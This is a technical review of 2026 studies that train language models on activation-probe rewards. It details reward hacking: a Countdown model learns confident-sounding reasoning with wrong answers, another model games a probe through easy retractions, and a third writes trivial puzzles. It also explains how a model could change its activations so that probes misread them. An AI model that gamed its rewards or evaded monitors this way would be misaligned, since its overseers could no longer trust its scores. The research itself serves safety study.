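A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other G − 1 solutions).

Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The checker still scored every solution, but its scores did not affect training.

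The probe read hidden states from a separate copy of the model. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded this copy from the latest checkpoint at every round, so it changed with the model, although they call it frozen.

They did two training runs of 100 steps each. Run A started from the model that had already been trained with the checker and had produced the outputs used to train the probe. Run B started from the earlier fine-tuned model. The table gives the average scores logged during training.

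| Step | Run A, probe | Run A, checker | Run B, probe | Run B, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In run A, the probe score began to diverge from the checker score between steps 30 and 40, and the checker score fell sharply over the next 20 steps. In run B, the two scores diverged from the start. The probe had been trained on a different model's outputs, which may have made it easier to exploit in that run.

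Yeung and Ramaswamy report losses of 25 points for run A and 22 for run B, but these figures come from different measurements. The first is the fall in the score logged during training. In the later evaluation, first-answer accuracy fell by 31 points in run A (from 55.0% to 23.6%) and by 22 points in run B (from 29.0% to 7.3%). The log probably understates the damage because the checker still gives wrong answers a score of 0.1. If every wrong answer in run B was readable, an accuracy of 7.3% would give an average score of 0.073 + 0.1 × 0.927 = 0.166, which matches the final logged score.

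This failure was easier because the probe reads the hidden state before the model writes its answer, so nothing in the answer can affect the reward. A model that reasons convincingly and then writes a wrong expression gets the same reward as one that writes a correct expression after the same reasoning.

The penalty for moving away from the original model was also weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, so the final logged KL divergence of 0.54 in run B would give a penalty of only about 0.0005, while the probe score had risen by more than 0.5.

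### The style that earned high scores

Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for seven stylistic features in the reasoning: "let me", "step by step", "therefore", "the answer is", numbered steps, ordering words such as "next", and checking phrases such as "verified" or "this works". The table compares 8,000 outputs from run B's final model with 8,000 from the model trained with the checker.

| | Trained with the checker | Trained on the probe (run B) |
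|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of features, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Outputs with at least three features | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs with at least three features | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between features and correctness | 0.32 | 0.025 |

The probe had probably learned to associate this style with correct answers, so training on its score produced the style without the correct answers. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, run B's model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84. *VeriGate* (2026) reports similar behaviour when a reward model that scores reasoning steps replaces the checker. The trained model wrote well-structured but wrong solutions and overused certain stylistic words.

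The evidence for the style explanation is incomplete. The table compares Run B with the model trained with the checker, not with the fine-tuned model Run B started from, so it doesn't show how common the style was at the start. Yeung and Ramaswamy also didn't test whether adding these phrases to wrong solutions raised the probe score. And because they kept reloading the copy of the model that the probe read, some of the increase in score may have come from changes in the hidden states rather than in the text. Scoring the final texts with the original model's hidden states would separate the two causes.

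Yeung and Ramaswamy also describe the number of answers as an exploit, because run A's model learned to give many answers per output and run B's model learned to give only one. Changing the number of answers is unlikely to have earned any reward, because the answers come after the token that the probe reads. Elsewhere they report that their training code stopped each output after its first answer, so the extra answers appeared only in evaluation.

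### Steering again after the collapse

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering test on run A's final model. As a control, they tried a second direction, taken from a probe on tokens where the model expresses confidence. That direction also predicts correctness but is nearly perpendicular to the one used in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a random direction for comparison in each test.

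| Strength α | Optimised direction | Random | Control direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.7 | – | 27.8 | – |
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 28.4 | 29.9 |
| 1 | 25.3 | 17.0 | 24.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 22.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

At α = 1, the optimised direction did 8.3 points better than the random one, and the control direction did 1.5 points worse than random. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training turned the optimised direction from a predictor of correct answers into a partial cause of them.

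The data are too weak to support this conclusion. Each test used about 100 partly written solutions, so 8.3 points is about eight answers. If the two sets of results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. With three strengths to choose from, one such gap is even less surprising. At α = 2 the optimised direction did 5.2 points worse than the random one.

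Most of the gap also comes from a poor result for the random direction. Compared with no steering, the optimised direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. In the control test, a random direction of the same strength scored 25.8% on the same model, slightly above the optimised direction's 25.3%. Yeung and Ramaswamy treat +8.3 points as meaningful because the differences in the first steering test ranged only from −7.2 to +2.1. But three noisy results are too few to show how large a chance difference can be.

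### The probe as a baseline

A baseline is a number that training subtracts from the reward to reduce random variation in the updates. In RLOO, it is the average reward of the other solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose replacing those rewards with probe scores:

A_i = r_i − (average of v_j over the other G − 1 solutions),

where r_i is still the checker's score and v_j is the probe's score for solution j. They wrote the code for this design but did not run the experiment.

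The argument that it is safe is sound. Let π(y) be the model's probability of writing solution y, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A baseline b that doesn't depend on y changes the average update by

b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A solution that fools the probe therefore gains nothing, since its own probe score does not enter its advantage. A poor probe can still make training slower by making the updates noisier.

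This holds only if each solution's baseline excludes that solution. If the advantage were r_i − v_i, training would maximise the checker's score minus the probe's score, and the model would be rewarded for making correct solutions look wrong to the probe.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested a similar design. They sampled two answers per question and used the hidden states and token uncertainty from one answer to predict the baseline for the other. They kept retraining the probe, a linear regression, as the model changed. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 58.1 with this baseline and 56.4 with ordinary RLOO, which also used two answers per question. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 49.9 with this baseline and 48.3 with RLOO. In a separate test on mathematics, predicting an answer's baseline from that same answer lowered the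 score from 50.1 to 40.7, although that version also sampled only one answer per question.

A good baseline predicts how likely the model is to solve the question, so a probe that detects only question difficulty can still be useful here.

### Multiplying the probe by the checker

Yeung and Ramaswamy did run a second design, in which the reward is

r = c × p,

where c is the checker's score and p is the probe's. A wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, however highly the probe rates it. After 100 steps from the fine-tuned model, first-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training with the checker. The collapse did not recur.

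The gain of 2.8 points may be due to chance. It looks significant if all 8,000 outputs are treated as independent, but they come from only 500 questions. With one output per question, chance would produce a difference this large about 18% of the time. The 500 questions also appear to include the 94 that Yeung and Ramaswamy removed from their other tests for overlapping with the training questions.

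Multiplying correctness by the probe score limits over-optimisation but doesn't rule it out. Ignoring the 0.1 for wrong answers, a model that is right 60% of the time with an average probe score of 0.90 on its correct answers gets an average reward of 0.540. A model that is right 55% of the time but averages 0.99 on its correct answers gets 0.545. The reward can therefore rise when the model loses a little accuracy but adopts a style that the probe scores higher. A wrong answer can also get more reward than a correct one. For example, a wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 gets 0.099, while a correct answer with a score of 0.09 gets 0.09.

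Giving a small bonus only to correct answers avoids that last problem. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) give wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct answers 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, q/4), where q is a language model's rating of the reasoning from 1 to 5, so every correct answer earns at least 0.7. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) also restricts a learned bonus to answers that pass a checker.

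Tu and colleagues also tested versions in which wrong answers could earn a reward. Accuracy was 45.7% with the strict rule, 41.3% with a softer one and 39.1% when they added the two scores. The largest gap is only three of the 46 test problems. A language model judged which answers were correct, so a persuasive wrong proof could still have earned a reward.

### Selecting which samples to learn from

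In the third design, Yeung and Ramaswamy sampled eight solutions per question and trained only on the four with the highest probe scores, still using the checker's score as the reward. If the probe gives a wrong solution a high score, that solution is more likely to be among the four, but the checker gives it a low reward. When another of the four is correct, training makes the wrong solution less likely, so the design can correct some of the probe's mistakes instead of reinforcing them.

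First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, 1.5 points higher than with ordinary training, but this difference was also not significant with one output per question. The average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which means that at least 9% of outputs contained no answer, though Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the change as a style of answering early and correctly. If this run used the training code that stopped after the first answer, the probe also could not have selected directly for fewer answers.

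### Does less gradient access mean better outcomes?

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the outcome improves as the model gets less "gradient access" to the probe, meaning that the probe's score drives the training updates less directly. No gradient passes through the probe in any of their designs, because RLOO treats the probe's score as an ordinary number.

| Use in training | Checker also in the reward? | Tested on Countdown? | First-answer accuracy against comparison |
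|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone as the reward | No | Yes | −31 and −22 points |
| Checker × probe | Yes | Yes | +2.8 points, not significant |
| Probe selects four of eight samples | Yes | Yes | +1.5 points, not significant |
| Probe as baseline | Yes | No | – |

The first row is compared with the starting model, and the next two with ordinary training using the checker. Results differed greatly between training on the probe alone and training that kept the checker, but they showed no gradual trend as the probe's influence increased. Multiplication gives the probe more influence than selection does, yet it had slightly higher measured accuracy, and neither design clearly beat ordinary training.

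The checker explains this pattern at least as well as gradient access does. All three safer designs keep the checker in the reward, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of limiting the probe's influence. A further experiment could separate them by letting the probe choose the best samples and training the model to imitate those samples, without using the checker. The update would not use the probe's score directly, but repeated rounds would still favour solutions that fool the probe.

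This also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about tasks without a checker, such as open-ended writing. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that their three safer designs matter even more for such tasks, but all three, as tested or proposed, depend on the checker's score. Of the uses they tested, only selection and abstention work without a checker once the probe is trained, and training it still requires correctness labels.

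The training results also come from only one task, one algorithm and the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion-parameter replication covers only reading the probe, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would collapse in the same way. Repeating the training experiment would be fairly cheap, since the two runs that trained on the probe's score and their evaluations cost about $185 in computing time.

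## Training on rewards read from a frozen copy: hallucinations and practice problems

Training on a probe's score can improve the real outcome as well as the score. In two 2026 projects, the probe read the hidden states of an unchanging copy of a language model while training changed the model that wrote the text. After training, one model made fewer false claims, and others wrote more practice problems of a useful difficulty. In both projects, training also raised the reward in unwanted ways, and one probe failed completely when it was the only source of reward for valid problems.

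### Two routes to a high reward

A model can raise a probe's score without doing better work. It can write text that the probe scores too highly, such as a wrong solution in the style typical of correct ones, or it can change its own activations so that the same text gets a higher score.

Let f be the probe, and let h_θ(x, y) be the hidden states that a model with weights θ computes for question x and answer y. If the probe reads the model in training, the reward is

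R = f(h_θ(x, y)),

which can change with θ even if x and y stay the same. Models trained against probes on their own activations can learn to produce activations that the probe misreads.

A frozen reader closes this route. It is a copy of the model that keeps its original weights θ₀ and processes the finished text, so the reward becomes

R = f(h_θ₀(x, y)).

With a frozen copy reading the text, each text has a fixed score, so the model can earn more only by writing something different. It can still earn a high score with text that misleads the probe, and the probe may make more mistakes as the model's writing moves away from the probe's training examples. The frozen copy also takes up memory and has to process every sample. The copy in the Countdown experiment was not frozen, because it changed during training.

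### Finding and repairing false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) used a frozen reader to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on about 20,000 prompts asking for long factual answers about subjects such as medicine, law and famous people.

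The method uses four probes. The first marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim, such as a date or a citation, and the second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is at least 0.7, the model receives the claim in a separate prompt and writes a short continuation that keeps, corrects or retracts it. The third probe scores corrections and the fourth scores retractions. In one example, the model had written that the European Commission blocked a Siemens takeover in 2005, but the real decision came in 2019. The model retracted the claim, writing that it knew of no such decision in 2005.

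Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, supplied the labels. It listed about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with a web search. It judged 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the rest were undecided. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded 659,000 of its corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions, which don't require the model to know the right answer.

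During training, the frozen copy of Gemma supplied the hidden states for all four probes. It also judged the text of each repair. An illegible or badly formatted repair received −0.2, and one that was too vague or mentioned the fact-checking set-up received 0. Otherwise the reward depended on p, the probe's estimate of the chance that the repair was successful:

correction: r = clip(p)

retraction: r = 0.65 × clip(p − λ),

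where clip limits a number to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. Corrections that failed a stricter test of specificity could earn at most 0.65. The number λ started at zero and changed at each step by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), to keep retractions near 40% of the repairs.

With λ = 0.1, for example, a correction with p = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.80, and a retraction with the same p gets 0.46. If 70% of the repairs in the next batch are retractions, λ rises to 0.16 and that retraction's reward falls to 0.42. Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 steps, with 32,768 repairs per step and 32 alternatives for each claim.

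### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions. This figure is for the trained model with the probes running alongside it, repairs inserted into the answer, and 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim. The table separates these parts, using averages over three training runs calculated from the published counts. The third column subtracts successful repairs and adds true claims that the system wrongly corrected or retracted.

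| System | False claims per answer | After counting repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted repairs | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with probes and inserted repairs | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 repairs | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone therefore gives a 10% reduction, and running the probes alongside the untrained model gives 31%. The two together give 57%, and best-of-32 selection adds about one percentage point.

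Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 points differently. They attribute 10 to the trained model's own writing, 35 to the effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the answer, and 13 to the repairs themselves. After the model has corrected itself once, it makes fewer false claims in the text that follows. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that this effect is 24.9 points for the untrained model, so much of the effect doesn't depend on training.

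The 58% reduction includes false claims that the model retracted in the text that followed, although those claims still appear in the answers. If they are not counted as removed, the reduction is 45%. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of the claims caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and failed to deal with the other 42%.

Selection helped much more before training. When the original model wrote repairs separately, without inserting them, it successfully handled 17% of the caught claims in one attempt, 31% with the best of 32 attempts, and 34% with the best of 256. This test used four times as many candidates as the largest SWIFT test, and the success rate did not decline. However, a majority vote first decided whether to keep, correct or retract the claim, so the probe chose among fewer than 256 candidates. When Gemma instead rated its own repairs in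 words, the success rate with the best of 256 was only 22%.

Gemini graded both the training data and these results, so the evaluation would miss any Gemini mistakes that the model had learned to exploit. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand to reduce this risk. Some successful corrections also contain less information than the original claim. In one case, the model had invented a road accident as an example of severe bleeding. Its correction listed general causes of blood loss, and Gemini marked the claim as fixed.

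Reinforcement learning did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the repair data. In a single run, the fine-tuned model made 39% fewer false claims with the probes running alongside it and repairs inserted. Without the probes, it made as many false claims as the original model.

### Costs and side effects

Scoring the repairs for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 in computing time. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the reward probes. At the same price per search, grading 659,000 repairs for those labels would cost about $23,000. Including that cost, Gemini would be roughly 13 times as expensive for a single run, though later runs could reuse the probes. Goodfire gives a cost of about $2,500 for the whole training run, which is hard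 to reconcile with $3,818 for scoring alone.

Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by two points or less. The largest change was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Some of these tests may be insensitive, because the original model scored only 23.3% on MATH, while Google reports 83.8%. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better in 508 of 999 pairs. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so its errors did not fall just because it made fewer claims.

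The reward probes still worked after training when they read the trained model instead of the frozen copy. Whichever model they read, the best of 32 repairs succeeded about 55% of the time. But a single repair succeeded 52% of the time, so the test would barely have detected a weaker probe. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was much easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment can't show this, because changing the hidden states without changing the text earned no reward.

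The training record does show signs of over-optimisation. Early on, the model shifted towards retracting claims, which was an easier way to earn a reward than correcting them. By step 60, successful retractions had risen from 13% to 50% of caught claims, while successful corrections had fallen from 4% to 3%. By step 96, retractions had fallen to 21% and corrections had risen to 10%, probably because λ had made retracting less rewarding.

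The model also almost stopped defending true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, of which there was about one per answer. It kept 37% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards. The reward encouraged this because it favoured corrections and retractions and gave no credit for keeping a claim. The reward probes had also been trained only on attempts to repair false claims, with no examples of repairs that spoiled true ones. The 58% figure already counts each spoiled claim as an error.

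In about 3% of answers, inserted repairs derailed the text. In one answer about a real court case, the model corrected a detail, later said it had never heard of the case, and then kept retracting what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues had earlier tried using Gemma's written ratings as the reward, but this made the model hallucinate more.

### Rewarding problems of the right difficulty

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, applied the same idea to writing practice problems. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming works best with problems that a model solves only some of the time, because the model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Measuring difficulty requires running a second model, the solver, several times on each problem, and one attempt to fix a software bug can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues' system, PROPEL,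 trains a probe on past results and uses the probe's score instead.

A problem counts as useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts. This label is noisy. A problem the solver gets right a quarter of the time, in the middle of the target range, meets the criterion in only 79% of tests, and one it gets right half the time still meets it in 36%.

Wolf and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to write mathematics problems and code puzzles for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve. In a code puzzle, the solver sees a hint and some inputs and outputs of a Python function, and has to write a function that behaves the same way. In a third test, a 27-billion-parameter model introduced bugs into real Python projects and the original version of the same model tried to fix them. The solver had only three attempts at each bug, and a bug counted as useful if some succeeded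 and others failed.

The probes predicted usefulness only slightly better than chance. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on useful and on other problems, was 59% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. They read a frozen copy of the model that was learning to write problems, and the reward was

r = −0.2 if the problem is invalid, and r = f(x) if it is valid,

where f(x) is the probe's raw score. An automatic check decides validity, for example by running the code or confirming that a bug makes a test fail. This validity gate stops the model from earning a high score with a problem that nobody could use.

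Another version trains two probes and uses the lower of their scores as the reward for each valid problem. If the probes give one problem 2.0 and −0.5 and another 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are −0.5 and 0.6, so a problem that only one probe scores highly gets a low reward. Taking the lowest score also limited over-optimisation when reward models that read text were used to select answers.

Wolf and colleagues also measured how much the reward varied across 512 problems from the untrained model, because even an accurate probe gives training little signal if it scores every problem almost equally. Across twelve probes, this variance correlated at 0.74 with how much the reward rose in a short training run. The correlation was 0.95 among the six mathematics probes but −0.20 among the six puzzle probes, so they use the check only to reject probes whose scores barely vary. The check also predicts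 gains in the reward, which may not mean the problems become more useful.

### How many useful problems the models wrote

The table gives percentages before and after training with a single probe. Wolf and colleagues measured them by running the solver on new problems, without using the probe's score. For mathematics, the useful share covers only problems whose answer two other models agreed on. For bugs, it covers only those with at least two completed attempts, and the last column gives the share of edits made to the most frequently edited file.

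| Problems | Useful | Valid | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles, 3B solver | 10.1 → 20.0 | 66.5 → 90.9 | 31.8 → 73.5 |
| Code puzzles, 7B solver | 5.3 → 12.6 | 67.5 → 88.3 | 29.3 → 67.4 |
| Mathematics, 3B solver | 24.7 → 41.9 | 96.6 → 96.0 | 60.5 → 75.1 |
| Mathematics, 7B solver | 16.6 → 27.9 | 96.6 → 95.7 | 60.5 → 51.6 |
| Bugs, projects used in training | 21.8 → 26.6 | 77.7 → 80.4 | 73.7 → 69.4 |
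| Bugs, new projects | 9.8 → 19.6 | 83.6 → 75.1 | 60.5 → 71.8 |

Part of the improvement in code puzzles comes from the validity gate, which needs no probe. For the 3B solver, the share of valid puzzles that were useful rose from 15% to 22%, so better-chosen difficulty explains only a little more than half of the doubling. For the 7B solver, the share rose from 8% to 14%. Almost all the mathematics problems were valid from the start, so their gains are clearer evidence that the probe helped.

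Training on the probe's score worked better than training on the solver's actual results. On code puzzles for the 3B solver, running the solver during training raised the useful share to only 14.0% and took 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 to label the probe's training data. The reward from running the solver may have been too sparse. If each puzzle has a 10% chance of being useful, 65% of groups of four contain no useful puzzle, and that reward can't distinguish which of the four came closest. The probe gives each of them a different score.

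The bug results are less certain because they come from one training run. In new projects, 6 of 61 bugs were useful before training and 29 of 148 afterwards. If the bugs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. Training also made many bugs too hard. The share that every attempt fixed fell from 72% to 20%, but the share that no attempt fixed rose from 18% to 61%. This may be because the chosen probe was linear. If difficulty lies along a single direction in the hidden states, a linear score can be highest for the hardest bugs or the easiest ones, but not for those in between.

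A frozen reader needs only text, so it can score another model's output. Wolf and colleagues kept the Qwen probe and reader but trained Mistral-7B to write the problems. The share of mathematics problems that were useful rose from 7.4% to 26.4%. For code puzzles, the useful share rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, but the valid share also rose, from 39.6% to 67.4%, so the proportion of valid puzzles that were useful hardly changed.

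### Collapse onto one kind of problem

After training for the 3B solver, about 74% of the code puzzles involved sorting. One puzzle that counted as useful sorts a list and then adds up the numbers one by one, which just gives the sum of the list. The solver succeeded in two of eight attempts, but it is hard to see what a model would learn from this puzzle. Solve rate is itself a proxy for the value of a practice problem, and Wolf and colleagues don't report whether training on the new problems improved a solver.

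Using the lower of two probe scores made the puzzles less concentrated on one topic but also reduced the gains. For the 7B solver, the most common topic's share fell from 67% to 54%, and the share of useful puzzles fell from 12.6% to 9.8%, still well above the original 5.3%. For the 3B solver, the most common topic's share fell only from 74% to 69%, well within the variation between runs.

Wolf and colleagues got better results by adding a second probe. Its negative examples were valid puzzles that the first probe had overrated. In a single run with the lower of the two probes' scores as the reward, 15.3% of puzzles were useful, and the most common topic made up 32% of puzzles, about the same share as before training.

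When they used another such corrective probe alone, only 1.8% of the puzzles were useful, down from the original 10.1%. Almost all the puzzles were valid, but they were very easy text-manipulation exercises, and the solver got 89% of them right on every attempt. This happened even though the reader was frozen and the validity gate was in place, so neither prevents a model from exploiting a bad score.

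A weaker KL penalty gave more useful problems but less variety, and with a coefficient of 0.02 the mathematics run collapsed completely. Wolf and colleagues chose 0.1 for mathematics and 0.05 for puzzles. They also tried removing the validity gate and replacing the raw score with a probability, but keeping both the gate and the raw score gave the best overall balance of usefulness and variety.

### Probes that read the model in training

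Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used probes without a frozen copy to detect when Qwen3-4B exploited loopholes in its tasks. On coding problems, penalising the answers that the probe flagged made the probe less accurate. In most runs the model still learned to use the loophole, and its accuracy ended slightly below its starting level. Leaving flagged answers out of training kept the hidden states stable, but the model could still exploit mistakes that the probe made from the start. On medical questions, leaving out flagged answers worked well when combined with a lower detection threshold and easier training questions. The model agreed with patients' wrong suggestions no more often than one trained without the loophole, and performance fell by about one point. The probe failed on biographies, where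 the share of claims that were true fell from 23% before training to 11%. Good behaviour during training also doesn't show that a probe still works. In one coding run the model never used the loophole, yet the probe's detection rate on a separate set of loophole answers fell from 89% to 48%.

### Why these rewards worked better than Countdown's

Predictive accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The Countdown probe had an AUROC of up to 0.98, but the model still lost 25 points when trained on the probe's score. Training on scores from PROPEL's probes, which were barely better than guessing, roughly doubled the number of useful puzzles. The setups also differed in several other ways.

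| | Countdown | False claims | Code puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that the probe read | Reloaded every round | Frozen | Frozen |
| What the probe could read | Reasoning before the answer | Finished repair | Finished puzzle |
| Other checks in the reward | None | Legible and specific text | Code runs |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Training steps | 100 | 360 | Up to 50 |

What each probe could read probably mattered a great deal. The Countdown probe couldn't respond to the answer itself, while the probes in the other two projects could respond to everything the model had written.

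The tasks also made it easier to earn the reward as intended. Gemma could retract a doubtful claim without knowing the truth, and Qwen could make a puzzle less trivial. The Countdown model had to find more correct expressions, which may have been harder than adopting a style that the probe overrated. Prasad and colleagues likewise suggest that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in their set-up, but note that further optimisation could change this.

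The KL coefficients are only a rough guide, because the rewards have different scales and the bug-writing run used no KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues also screened their settings and checkpoints for signs of collapse before reporting results. Stopping at step 20 would have avoided most of the damage in one of the two Countdown runs.

Neither project compared training on a frozen copy's activations with training on the model's own, using the same probe, so the benefit of freezing is unmeasured. Repeating the Countdown experiment once with a truly frozen copy and once with a probe at the end of the answer would show how much each change helps.
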